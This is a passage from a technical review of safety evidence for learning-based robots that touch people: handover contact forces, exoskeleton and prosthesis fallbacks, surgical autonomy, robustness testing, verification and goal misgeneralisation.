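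The real arm, now with a safety layer, did 30 handovers with each of twelve people, three for every combination of five objects and two hand positions. The force perpendicular to the palm stayed below 10 newtons in all 360 handovers, below 7 in 95 per cent of them and below 3 in most. The cylinder and the screw produced the highest typical forces and the cube the lowest, and forces were higher when the hand was closer to the robot. Some people consistently experienced higher forces than others, probably because of how they held their hands. The statistical test of these differences has degrees of freedom that match eight participants, not twelve, and the paper does not mention excluding anyone.

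The sensor may also have missed the peak forces. It sat in the robot's wrist, behind the gripper, so it did not measure the force on the palm directly. It took 250 readings a second, one every 4 milliseconds, while DGUV recommends at least 1,000 a second. In the spring model, a collision between a 0.93-kilogram gripper and a free hand lasts about 7 milliseconds, so the peak could fall between two readings. A real palm may be softer than the model's spring, which would lengthen the contact and make the low sampling rate less of a problem.

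### Whether the energy cap guarantees 50 newtons

The safety layer on the real arm is a control barrier function based on kinetic energy. Every 4 milliseconds it compares the commanded speed v with the limit

½mv² ≤ 0.30 J

Mulkana and colleagues use a mass m of 0.93 kilograms, so the highest permitted speed is √(2 × 0.30 / 0.93), or about 0.80 metres per second. The layer slows any faster command to this speed without changing its direction. They conclude that this keeps the contact force at or below 50 newtons.

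The spring model does not support that conclusion. At 0.80 metres per second, the force is about 133 newtons on a free hand and 212 newtons on a clamped one. Both are below the 280 newtons allowed for a brief impact but far above the 50 newtons that the cap is supposed to guarantee. At the same energy, the force on a free hand would stay within 50 newtons only if the hand's stiffness were at most about 11 newtons per millimetre, which is close to the value for an abdomen. With the hand's usual stiffness, the cap would have to be about 0.30 metres per second for a free hand and 0.19 for a clamped one to keep the force within 50 newtons.

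The researchers chose 0.30 joules empirically, but the forces in their simulator may have been too low. The simulator appears to advance in steps of 1/60 of a second, more than twice as long as the collision. Stopping 0.93 kilograms from 0.80 metres per second over one step takes an average force of 45 newtons, just below the limit. The peak force in a real collision is higher because the hand stops the gripper sooner.

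The mass is also doubtful. The paper gives 0.93 kilograms for the arm and gripper together, whereas Thumm's team calculated 4.26 kilograms for a different arm. If the effective mass of the Glasgow arm were 3 kilograms, the force on a clamped hand at the capped speed would be about 380 newtons, well above the standard's limit for a brief impact.

Even a much lower cap would not limit sustained pressure. A robot that has clamped a hand and stopped moving has no kinetic energy, but its motors can still push. This arm follows position commands, so it may push harder the further the hand holds it from its target. The arm therefore also needs a force monitor that stops or releases it.

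The layer guarantees that the commanded speed never exceeds 0.80 metres per second, whatever the policy proposes. The forces below 10 newtons were only observed, and they reflect the whole system, including the participants, whom the researchers had told to act cautiously. In the spring model, 10 newtons on a free hand corresponds to an impact at only 0.06 metres per second. This suggests that the cap had little effect at the moment of contact, and that the policy's slow final approach, the softness of the palms or the participants' care kept the forces low. The team did not run the real arm without the layer, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

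A manufacturer could not use the 10-newton result to show that the arm meets its limit, because DGUV states that contact measurements must not rely on speed or force limits that are not safety functions. A learned policy's gentleness therefore does not count unless the manufacturer has assured it as a safety function. The tester has to replace the policy with a program that commands the highest speed and force the safety functions allow, then measure the impact on a fixed device with the right spring.

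### Compliance trained into the policy

A policy can also learn to yield after contact has begun. In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot to hug people, shake hands and help someone stand up. In these tasks contact lasts for seconds and may involve the hands, elbows and shoulders at once.

During training, the software calculates how each of these points would move if a spring and damper pulled it towards its target:

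f = K_p (x_target − x) + K_d (v_target − v)

Here x is the point's position, v is its velocity, and K_p and K_d set the strength of the spring and the damper. If f exceeds a chosen limit between 5 and 15 newtons, the software scales it down to the limit. A second spring represents a person who resists the robot or pulls its arm. The policy earns reward when the simulated robot moves as this model predicts, so it learns to give way when someone pushes harder than the limit. The limit is one of the policy's inputs, so an operator can choose 5 newtons for holding a balloon and a higher value for supporting someone as they stand up.

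In a simulated hug in which the partner tried to pull away, the force at the robot's hand settled at about 10 newtons with a new policy that limits force. It exceeded 20 newtons with a policy trained without outside forces, and 13 newtons with one trained to withstand strong pushes. When the researchers pulled the real robot's wrist with a force gauge, those two policies resisted with peaks of 24.59 and 51.14 newtons, respectively. The new policy, with its limit set to 10 newtons, let the arm move at around that force, within a range of 5 to 15 newtons.

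This training addresses the sustained pressure that *ContactRL*'s energy cap leaves out, but it provides little evidence about hard impacts. The springs that represent people in training have a stiffness of at most 250 newtons per metre, 1/300 that of the spring that represents a hand in contact measurements. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their springs do not reproduce friction or the behaviour of human tissue.

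The policy also learns to stay within the limit, but nothing in the published design enforces it. The training penalty for excessive force starts only when the force exceeds the chosen limit by 10 newtons, and the real robot occasionally overshot by 1 to 3 newtons. That overshoot is harmless in a hug limited to 10 newtons, but it shows that the operator is setting a target rather than a guaranteed maximum. To claim a maximum force, a manufacturer would need a separate monitor that covers the arms and shoulders as well as the hands. Lu's team suggests that more precise control may require additional touch sensors. The monitor would also need a safe response, since a humanoid that switches off its motors during a hug could fall on the person it is holding.

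## Set requirements for robots that act on a patient's body

Switching off the motors makes most factory robots safer, but it can injure a patient who is leaning on the machine. A medical robot therefore needs requirements for what it does after a fault, and these may change during a task. Its manufacturer also has to show that it benefits patients, because a patient has no reason to accept the risks of an exoskeleton that does not help.

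### How patients differ from factory workers

An exoskeleton pushes on the thighs at every step, and a surgical instrument may hold tissue for minutes. For contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting the size of the force, its rate of change and its impulse, which is force added up over time. A limit on size alone would let a strap press on the same patch of skin for hours. They also warn that position targets can make a robot push hard against a stiff surface, such as a leg in spasm.

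A worker can usually pull a hand away or press stop, but a patient may be sedated, paralysed or unable to speak after a stroke, and someone with nerve damage may not feel a strap cutting in. The factory pressure limits are based on pain thresholds from people who could feel the pressure, so they are not evidence of what is safe for fragile skin or a numb foot.

Patients also differ greatly. *Exo-Plore* (Leem, 2026) found in simulations that the best hip assistance changes almost linearly with the severity of the gait disorder. A setting that suits a mild limp may be wrong for a severe one, so the operating conditions have to state severity as well as diagnosis. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that medical expertise is often unwritten, which makes it hard to list what a healthcare system must do. For example, a physiotherapist may sense that a patient's knee is about to give way, but the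 manufacturer has to turn this into something a sensor can measure.

What counts as a benefit depends on the robot's purpose. An exoskeleton that replaces lost strength should make walking easier while the patient wears it. Therapy after a stroke should leave the patient walking better without the robot, and a machine that moves a passive leg along a perfect path may not achieve that. According to the review *Recent Advances in Sensor-Based Upper-Limb and Hand Exoskeletons for Post-Stroke Rehabilitation*, one barrier to clinical use is that a reward for accurate tracking is easier to write than one for the quality of recovery.

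### Choose a safe fallback for every phase

A fallback is what the robot does when its policy, a sensor or a motor fails. An arm on a bench can stop completely, but a robot acting on a patient's body must bring the patient to a state in which they can remain unharmed until help arrives.

1. Divide the task wherever the support changes, for example when a foot leaves the ground or an instrument grips tissue.
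2. For each phase, work out what happens if the motors go limp, lock, hold their last force, fade it out or carry on slowly.
3. Choose the response that leads to a state the patient can stay in, and write down for how long.
4. Estimate the time from the fault to an injury. Detecting the fault and completing the response must together take less time than this.
5. Check that the response works without the part that failed, including the power supply.
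6. Trigger the fallback on purpose at the worst moment of each phase, first on a test rig and then, if it is safe to do so, with a wearer in a harness.

The table applies the first three steps to several devices. The fallbacks are starting points for analysis, not tested designs.

| Device and phase | How a simple stop could injure | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Hip exoskeleton, foot swinging up to a stair | A locked hip stops the foot short of the step | Let the hip move freely |
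| Hip exoskeleton, pushing up on the higher foot | A sudden loss of torque leaves a weak wearer to lift the body alone | Fade the torque while the wearer holds a handrail |
| Powered knee prosthesis, weight on the leg | A limp knee buckles | Resist bending |
| Powered knee prosthesis, leg swinging | A knee locked while bent cannot take the next step | Let the leg straighten, then resist bending |
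| Surgical grasper holding tissue | A rigid hold may tear tissue that moves with breathing | Keep a low grip force and yield to the movement |
| Dressing robot, sleeve at the elbow | A rigid arm traps the patient's arm | Yield, then release the garment |

A fallback that depends on the phase of the step needs a reliable way to detect it. The policies in the hip exoskeletons discussed below work directly from leg movements and never classify the phase, which helps them assist smoothly when the wearer switches activities. The fallback would therefore need its own source of information, such as pressure sensors under the feet, and those sensors would become part of the safety function.

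### What the hip exoskeleton trials measured

Luo and colleagues trained three networks together. One made the simulated person move like the recorded subject, another computed how strongly to activate each muscle, and the third controlled the exoskeleton. They modeled the straps as springs and dampers because the torque that reaches a leg through soft straps differs from the torque the motors produce.

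Eleven able-bodied adults aged 22 to 34 tested the controller, eight in each activity. The savings below compare their energy use with and without the device.

| Activity | Average saving | Range across participants |
|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1.25 m/s | 24.3% | 19.9 to 30.8% |
| Running at 2 m/s | 13.1% | 7.6 to 20.8% |
| Climbing 65 steps a minute | 15.4% | 8.7 to 25.7% |

None of the eleven participants were patients, and nine had used an exoskeleton before. The three women took part only in the walking trials, so the results for running and stairs come from men alone. Each trial lasted five minutes. The stair trials covered only climbing, and none of the trials measured whether the device prevents or causes falls.

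As a fallback, the controller cuts the assistance to zero and the wearer takes over if the hip's range of motion differs by more than 50 per cent from the reference movement used in training. This is reasonable for a healthy adult, but a patient may need the assistance most when walking badly. The check may also be slow, because measuring a range of motion takes a whole stride, about 1.1 seconds at an ordinary walking pace, and someone who trips has less time than that.

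*Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (Yuan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested a heavier hip exoskeleton on eight healthy adults. With its motors off, the 5.94-kilogram device increased the energy they used to walk by 13.1 per cent compared with not wearing it. With assistance, they used 19.7 per cent less energy than with the motors off, but only 9.1 per cent less than without the device. The 9.1 per cent figure is the one that matters for patients, because they choose between wearing the exoskeleton and leaving it at home. A fallback to zero torque also leaves the wearer worse off than having no exoskeleton, because they still carry its weight.

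In the paper's figures, each participant's measured savings ranged from 1.8 to 19.5 per cent compared with walking without the device. Two measurements of the same person walking without it differed by 6.9 per cent on average, and three participants' savings were smaller than that. The group as a whole clearly benefited, but the trial cannot show that those three did.

Simulated reductions in effort are a poor substitute for such trials. In Yuan's simulation, assistance reduced muscle activation by 6.1 per cent, and no one could have predicted the 19.7 per cent drop in energy use from that figure. *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (Park, Song and Kang, 2026) reports reductions in simulated muscle activation of up to 3.4 per cent for another hip policy. That result supports further testing, but not a claim about how tired a wearer will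 be.

When Yuan's team left out the last stage of training, the simulated policy commanded maximum torque for most of the stride and reversed it abruptly as the foot left the ground. The finished policy moved smoothly, but a manufacturer should still enforce limits on the torque and its rate of change outside the network. The finished policy also increased the wearers' hip range of motion from 44 to 62 degrees, which a stiff or painful hip may not tolerate as easily as a healthy one. The team did not measure how the knees and ankles adapted.

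One participant also walked up and down ramps and stairs on an outdoor circuit without needing a safety intervention. This shows the policy can work on stairs, but one person's circuit gives almost no information about how often it would fail there.

### Helping a wearer stay upright

An exoskeleton could help a wearer who loses balance to recover, instead of switching off. In *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation*, Tagliaferri and Kang (2026) trained an ankle controller with a simulated person standing on a floor that suddenly slid backwards. The simulated person learned its reactions from motion recordings of a single subject. On the real device, the controller uses only motion sensors and does not need to detect the disturbance separately.

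Five healthy people who had not contributed to the training data tested the controller. The benefit depended on their weight and how they normally recover their balance. This matters for older adults, who may react more slowly or take a step where a younger person would sway. A manufacturer would have to show that the controller helps older adults after pushes from several directions, and that it does not push the wrong way when someone deliberately leans or sits down.

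*Control Method in Coordinated Balance with the Human Body* (Qin, Xing and colleagues, 2025) combines an RL balance controller for a rehabilitation exoskeleton with a separate recogniser for abnormal commands. Such a recogniser could trigger the fallback, but the researchers built theirs with data from the controller's training and evaluation, so it may miss kinds of failure that those data do not contain.

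### Moving from healthy volunteers to stroke patients

*Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) notes that earlier controllers trained in simulation had worked on healthy participants but had not been extended to impaired gait. RL has been used with patients in a different way, to adjust a conventional controller.

*Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Bilateral Skill Transfer Control of Soft Exoskeleton* tested a soft suit on a treadmill with ten patients paralysed on one side. The suit bends and straightens the weak knee by twisting strings. A conventional controller makes the weak leg follow the movement of the healthy one, and RL adjusts the stiffness and damping. The patient therefore guides the weak leg with the healthy one, which the paper presents as a safety feature, but the suit could also copy a stumble.

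The review of arm and hand exoskeletons similarly considers RL most practical in the near term when it adjusts the level of help and leaves joint torques to a certified low-level controller. The manufacturer can then check, before treatment, the full range of settings the policy may choose from.

Ou, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation*, define such a range explicitly. For each joint, the policy chooses a ratio β between 0 and 1, and the exoskeleton aims for the angle

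q_command = q_stroke + β (q_healthy − q_stroke)

If the patient's knee would bend by 30 degrees at some point in the step and a healthy knee by 60, a ratio of 0.5 gives a target of 45 degrees. Ou and colleagues call the range between the two movements a safe corridor.

The corridor limits the target angle but not the force. If a spasm holds the knee at 30 degrees, 15 degrees short of its target, the controller pushes in proportion to that gap, so the device needs a separate torque limit. The policy also chooses a different ratio for each joint, so it could combine a healthy hip movement with the patient's own knee movement. The resulting posture would not appear in either original gait and might catch the foot on the ground.

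The researchers tested the method on recorded gait data from 50 stroke survivors, without an exoskeleton. Compared with training from scratch, it reduced the total squared tracking error from 14.87 to 11.94, with improvements at the hip and knee. If the total is the sum for the hip, knee and ankle, the ankle error rose slightly, from 2.36 to 2.47. That would matter because many stroke patients have trouble lifting the front of the foot. Recorded data also cannot show how a patient reacts to being pushed. *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of RL in healthcare (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), warns that good results on past data may reflect imitation of flawed practice instead of better decisions.

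### Tuning a powered knee prosthesis

A powered knee carries the wearer's weight, so a bad setting can make the leg buckle. Wen, Si and colleagues (2019), in *Online Reinforcement Learning Control for the Personalization of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*, used RL to tune such a knee while a person walked on it. The knee behaves like a spring with a damper:

torque = K (θ_e − θ) − B ω

Here θ is the knee angle, ω is its rate of change, K is the stiffness, B is the damping and θ_e is the angle at which the spring is relaxed. Each of the four phases of a step has its own K, B and θ_e, so a clinician would normally adjust twelve numbers by hand. The RL program changed these numbers to bring the knee's movement closer to a target gait.

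One able-bodied person and one person with an amputation tested it on a treadmill at a fixed speed. On average, the program reached the target movement after about 300 strides, or ten minutes. Luo and colleagues note that the study only covered following a predefined movement. A knee that moves normally may still be tiring or uncomfortable to use, so the next trials would have to measure energy use, stability and comfort in more people with amputations.

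Here the robot learns while a person is wearing it, so the developer has to limit how much the settings can change between strides. The developer also has to test combinations at the edges of the permitted range, because a stiffness that is safe with one damping value may not be safe with another. The wearer should use a harness or handrail during tuning. After tuning, the clinician can check the final twelve numbers and lock them, which is far easier than checking a network that commands torque.

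### How much a surgical robot does by itself

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, sort surgical robots into six levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Follows the surgeon's commands | Controls every movement |
| 1, assistance | Guides or restricts movement | Keeps continuous control |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a chosen task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and watches |
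| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans and carries out the approved one | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Is not needed |

A robot's level of autonomy shows which decisions the manufacturer has to support with evidence and which remain with the surgeon. It does not measure risk, because a level 2 robot that cuts near an artery can do more damage than a level 3 robot that plans where to hold a camera.

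RL research has concentrated on single tasks. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Scheikl, Tagliabue and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to pull tissue aside so that a surgeon can see beneath it. Soft tissue looks different in a simulator, so the team used image translation to narrow the difference. The policy succeeded in half of its attempts on the real robot without retraining. In *Surgical embodied intelligence for generalized task autonomy in laparoscopic robot-assisted surgery*, Long, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined simulation-trained RL policies with a conventional controller, automated five assistive tasks on animal tissue and tried three of them in a live animal.

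In the best-known recent result, *SRT-H* (2025), researchers at Johns Hopkins University used human demonstrations rather than RL to train a robot to place clips and cut during gallbladder removal. One network gives instructions in words, including corrections after errors, and another turns them into movements. The robot completed the procedure on all eight pig gallbladders without human help. The organs came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes are also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 30 per cent. The experiment shows that a learned system can carry out a long surgical step, but it is not evidence that an RL policy would explore or behave safely in tissue.

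### Force during assisted dressing

A dressing robot must touch people who may be unable to move their arms away. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a dressing policy with RL in simulation, using different body sizes, postures and garments. Simulators do not accurately calculate the force of cloth on skin, so they also trained a second model on real force measurements. The robot uses this second model to predict the force of possible movements, then chooses one that advances the garment without exceeding a force limit.

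The robot outperformed earlier methods in 240 dressing trials with ten people. But its force limit is only as reliable as the second model's predictions. If a thumb catches in the sleeve in a way that the model's training data didn't cover, the robot may pull too hard. A conventional force monitor should therefore enforce the maximum, as in the factory arm.

### How far the evidence reaches

Test stages differ among medical robots. An exoskeleton can go from simulation to healthy volunteers, while a surgical robot needs tests on artificial models, animal tissue and live animals before it operates on a patient. The table lists the furthest stage each study reached and a claim that would need proof next.

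| Study | Furthest stage | Next claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, hip exoskeleton | Healthy volunteers | Patients with a stated impairment walk farther with it and do not fall more often |
| Yuan and colleagues, hip exoskeleton | Healthy volunteers | The benefit holds on stairs and for people with stiff hips |
| Tagliaferri and Kang, ankle exoskeleton | Healthy volunteers | Older adults recover from pushes in several directions |
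| Soft knee suit | Patients on a treadmill | Patients walk better without the suit after treatment than after ordinary therapy |
| Ou and colleagues, stroke assistance | Simulation and recorded patient data | A real device keeps its force within limits during a spasm |
| Wen and colleagues, knee prosthesis | One able-bodied person and one with an amputation | Tuning is safe and useful for many wearers away from a treadmill |
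| Scheikl and colleagues, tissue retraction | Laboratory robot | The policy moves real tissue without tearing it |
| Long and colleagues, surgical tasks | Live animal | The robot handles bleeding and unusual anatomy without added injury |
| *SRT-H*, gallbladder removal | Animal tissue | The robot performs as well in a live animal |
| Sun and colleagues, dressing | Human volunteers | Forces stay within limits for people with stiff or moving arms |

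A trial in patients does not provide stronger evidence for every claim. The treadmill study included patients, but it observed only ten people walking under supervision, so it cannot establish how often the suit would cause a fall at home.

### Whether a clinician can intervene in time

In Yuan's trials, an operator watched continuously and could press an emergency stop. At the highest hip speed measured, 251 degrees per second, the thigh would move through its 62-degree range in a quarter of a second. Few people could notice a wrong torque, decide what it means and press the button that quickly. The operator can keep a fault from continuing into later steps, but only an automatic device can limit the torque during the current step.

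For a surgical instrument, supervision works only if

v (t_notice + t_act + t_stop) < d

where v is the instrument's speed, d is its distance from tissue it must not damage, and the three times are those the surgeon needs to notice the error, the surgeon needs to act and the robot needs to stop. Suppose the total is 0.8 seconds and an artery is 2 millimetres away. The instrument may then approach at no more than 2.5 millimetres per second. At 10 millimetres per second, it would travel 8 millimetres before it stopped.

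Surgeons have more time to check an irreversible action when the robot waits for approval before taking it. For example, a robot could show where it will place a clip and proceed only after the surgeon agrees. Approval protects against a wrong choice of location but not against a slip during the movement, so the robot still needs limits on speed, force and workspace.

Stopping the robot may also not be enough to make the patient safe. If an instrument has cut a vessel, someone has to control the bleeding, and a surgeon who has been watching a screen needs time to take over the instruments. A manufacturer that relies on supervision should introduce faults without warning in realistic simulations or on artificial models, and measure the time until the patient would be safe again, not just the time until the surgeon presses the stop button. Some of these faults should occur at the end of a long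 session, after the supervisor has seen the robot work correctly for hours.

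## Show that the policy withstands disturbance and change

A force monitor or a shield can keep a robot within its limits on harm even when the policy makes a mistake. Some claims therefore don't require the policy itself to be robust, such as the claim that the robot stays within a 50-newton limit that a conventional monitor enforces.

However, safety layers also rely on sensors. If a shield uses the same camera as the policy, one knock to the camera gives both wrong input. A force monitor also does not react when the arm presses gently on the wrong part of the hand. And a policy that frequently triggers the safety layer is unusable. If the arm makes 100 handovers an hour and triggers the monitor in 5 per cent of them, it stops every 12 minutes on average. Robustness matters even more for an exoskeleton, because the wearer's balance may depend on the policy.

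### State the disturbance, its size and the outcome

Like "gently", the word "robust" is too vague to test. A testable claim would specify the disturbance, its maximum size and the outcome that counts. An example is that the arm still completes at least 99 per cent of handovers without triggering the force monitor when the measured position of the hand is wrong by up to 30 millimetres in any direction.

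Whether a policy appears to withstand disturbance can depend on which outcome is measured. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared robust RL methods under many kinds of disturbance. On a simulated arm that manipulates a drawer, two policies both scored 99.6 per cent for performance, but one stayed within its cost budget for the arm's joint limits in 84 per cent of episodes and the other in none.

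### Four sources of disturbance

**Sensor error and delay.** *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes sensor error as a change in the policy's input but not in the true state. For example, if the camera places the hand 5 millimetres lower than it is, the gripper aims too low. Delay causes the same mismatch for anything that moves. In Chen and colleagues' tests, delay reduced a simulated hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because a late correction made it fall.

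With **changed dynamics**, the sensors are accurate, but the same command produces a different movement because the part is heavier, the joint is worn or the floor is slippery. The change may develop over months, so a test on a new arm does not cover it.

A robot may work with people unlike those in its training. None of the six categories of disturbance that Chen's team uses is specifically about people, so developers have to translate human differences into physical ones. For example, a heavier hand changes the dynamics, and a dark glove changes what the camera detects. In *ContactRL*, a flat plate with one mass and one friction value represented the hand, so training included no hands that tremble or close around the part. People also react to the robot, which a fixed range of masses and friction values cannot represent.

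**Deliberate interference.** David Eklund, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, lists remote hacking, false sensor data and blocked communication among the threats to connected robots. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the camera images of two learned robot policies to provoke violations of rules based on ISO/TS 15066. On average, the attacks succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts for the most severe of three grades of violation, 67 per cent for the middle grade and 50 per cent for the least severe. They did not count an attack as successful if the robot only failed its task, because a stalled arm does not injure anyone.

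An attacker looks for the worst input, so an error that would almost never occur by chance may occur in every attack. Robustness to random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attack. The manufacturer first has to control who can reach the robot's network and sensors. It should also implement the force limit in hardware that an intruder cannot reprogram.

### The worst-case objective

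Robust RL maximises the worst-case result, and Xu and colleagues write this objective separately for each place where uncertainty can enter. For sensor error it is

max over π of min over s̃ of E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with aₜ chosen by π from s̃ₜ

The policy chooses its action from the sensed state s̃, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state s. For motor faults, the minimum is taken over the action that the motors carry out, and for changed dynamics, over the rules that determine the next state. Likewise, the expected safety cost must stay within its limit for every setting in the range, not only the simulator's usual ones.

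Solving this problem exactly is computationally intractable (NP-hard) for general ranges, so researchers often let the worst case vary independently for each state and action. This simplifies the calculation but can make the policy too cautious, because it must work even if a joint is badly worn in one posture and as good as new in the next. Distributionally robust RL instead uses information about how likely different conditions are. It tends to produce less cautious policies, but it needs a defensible estimate of those likelihoods, which a manufacturer may lack for a new product.

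### What a 5-millimetre error does

A robust policy should not react to a small sensing error with a large movement. Mathematicians express this as a Lipschitz condition, which He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, write as

‖π(o₁) − π(o₂)‖ ≤ K ‖o₁ − o₂‖

Here o₁ and o₂ are two observations, the bars denote the size of a difference, and K is the largest factor by which the policy can magnify that difference.

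Suppose a policy always moves the gripper 40 per cent of the way to the sensed position of the hand. For errors in the hand's position, K is 0.4. If the hand is 50 millimetres below the gripper, the correct step is 20 millimetres. If the camera places the hand 5 millimetres too low, the step is 22 millimetres, a change of 0.4 × 5 = 2 millimetres. With a K of 20, the same error could make the step wrong by 100 millimetres, unless another limit prevented it.

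Even with a small K, the gripper still moves step by step towards a point 5 millimetres below the surface of the palm. A hand held in the air gives way by that distance. If the hand is on a bench, compressing the standard's 75-newton-per-millimetre spring by 5 millimetres takes 375 newtons, far above the 140 newtons allowed for a clamped hand. The Lipschitz condition prevents sudden jumps, but the arm still needs a force limit to guard against a steady error. The smallest K is not the best either, because a policy with a K of zero ignores the hand altogether.

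Engineers can find an upper bound on K by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer of the network can stretch a difference. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) derives guarantees against sensor noise from the layer weights. The part-taking arm's network has two hidden layers and an output layer. If each could stretch a difference fivefold, the bound would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which would allow a 5-millimetre error to change the step by up to 62.5 centimetres. Such a bound is valid but useless, because the layers rarely all stretch the same difference by their maximum factors. More detailed calculations give tighter bounds.

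He and Nakamura instead add a penalty during training wherever the policy is more sensitive than they want. The penalty makes the policy smoother but does not guarantee a value of K, because reward can outweigh the penalty and it applies only to observations that occur in training.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation, which Luo and colleagues used for the hip exoskeleton, varies the simulator's settings so the policy has to learn movements that work across a range of them.

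*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports tests on a real walking robot in a facility that imitates the lunar surface. On an incline, a policy trained without randomisation fell in nine of ten trials. A policy trained with varied friction and some varied robot properties fell in some trials and succeeded in others. A third policy, trained with varied slopes as well, took about 15 minutes to train on one graphics processor and could cross uneven terrain. The policy trained without randomisation had done well in another test, so that test alone would not have revealed its weakness.

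Randomisation can thus require little computing, but choosing the ranges takes knowledge of the machine and the people around it. Very wide ranges may also make the policy slow and overly cautious in all conditions. Randomisation guarantees nothing for values outside the ranges. Even inside them, training optimises average performance, so a rare and dangerous combination of values has little influence on the policy.

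In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) address changes outside the training range by fitting a learned model of the robot's movement to the conditions it meets, then adapting the policy to that model. Their two-legged robots coped with a payload of 80 per cent of their weight and with an oiled floor. However, adaptation changes the policy, so evidence gathered for the old one no longer fully applies.

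### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a second program learns to make the policy fail. It may push the simulated robot or alter its sensor readings, within a set limit, while the policy learns to withstand these disturbances. This focuses training on the policy's current weaknesses, which random sampling might rarely find.

The developer has to train two programs, the policy and its adversary, that keep changing in response to each other. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can learn faster than the policy, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. A policy that survives has withstood only the disturbances its adversary found. It might still fail against a better adversary or a kind of disturbance that the adversary was not allowed to use.

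Chen and colleagues' comparison suggests that developers should not choose a training method solely by the disturbance it is designed to handle. A policy trained with domain randomisation did best under changed dynamics, as intended, but also under delays. A policy trained against an adversary that altered its observations did best under sensor errors, and also when the motors distorted its commands. These rankings depended on the task, so they may not hold for a handover.

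### Formal verification of the network

Formal verification calculates a bound that covers all inputs in a region, rather than sampling a few as random trials do. For the arm, the calculation might start with a box containing every hand position within 5 millimetres of the measured one. Software passes the box through the network, layer by layer, to obtain a region containing every action the policy could choose. It then uses the robot's equations of motion to find every position the gripper could reach, and repeats this for the next step. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes this kind of step-by-step analysis. If no region contains a dangerous state, the property holds for every hand position in the box.

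Verification programs usually replace the network's curves and corners with simpler outer bounds, so the regions tend to grow at each step. After many steps, they may include dangerous states that the real policy can never reach, and the proof then fails even though the policy is safe. Eklund also describes formal verification as computationally demanding. For methods based on sampled points, one reason is that the number of points needed to cover a space can grow exponentially with its dimensions (*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control*, 2026). Ten values for each of the arm's nine inputs make a billion combinations, and a colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 inputs.

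A proof about the network also depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. The stability guarantee in *ContractionPPO* (2026), for example, requires known bounds on the robot's dynamics and on how its observations change with its state. A proof that assumes a camera error of at most 30 millimetres does not apply if the true error is 40. Contact complicates such proofs, as it does barrier functions.

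For the arm that takes parts from a person's hand, a limited proof is more realistic than a proof of the whole handover. The manufacturer could try to prove that the policy never commands a fast downward step near the palm, provided the error in the hand's estimated position stays within an assumed maximum. Tests would then have to support that maximum, and the force monitor would still be needed during contact, which the proof wouldn't address.

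### Skilful movement towards the wrong goal

In the failures described so far, the robot lacks the skill to do its task and misses, falls or pushes too hard. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy keeps its skill under new conditions but pursues a different aim from the one its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained player still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

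Suppose a handover policy is rewarded for gripping the part, and in training the part always lies in the middle of the palm. The policy may learn to go to the middle of the palm rather than to the part. If a worker then holds the part on the fingertips, the arm approaches smoothly and closes its gripper gently on bare skin, keeping its force below 50 newtons. The training reward was correct, so this fault differs from one caused by a badly written reward. In *ContactRL*, the reward measures distance to the hand, so the reward would be a partial cause of the same behaviour.

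A performance test on familiar cases cannot detect that a policy has learned the wrong aim. Suppose a robot should reach for a part in a person's hand but has learned to reach for the middle of the palm. As long as the part lies there, both aims lead to the same movement, and 10,000 more such handovers would not show which one the policy learned. The tester has to move the part away from the middle of the palm to tell them apart.

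Including a few cases that separate the right aim from a wrong one in training may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such cases are rare enough, a policy with the wrong aim can still be almost optimal on average. If the part is off-centre in 1 per cent of training handovers, a policy that always goes to the middle of the palm loses at most 1 per cent of the maximum reward, and training may never correct it. In two of the paper's three maze games, domain randomisation produced the wrong aim until about 10 per cent of the levels separated it from the right one. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. Langosco's team found a great improvement at 2 per cent in the coin game. These results do not establish a safe percentage for handovers.

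Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the cases with the greatest regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the policy earns. A policy that ignores the part has high regret whenever the part is off-centre, so training selects more of these cases. In one maze game, all the regret-based methods learned the right aim when only 1 per cent of levels were of this kind. In another, one of them did worse than domain randomisation because it misjudged the best achievable reward. The approach also needs a simulator that can produce the separating cases and a reward that is correct in them.

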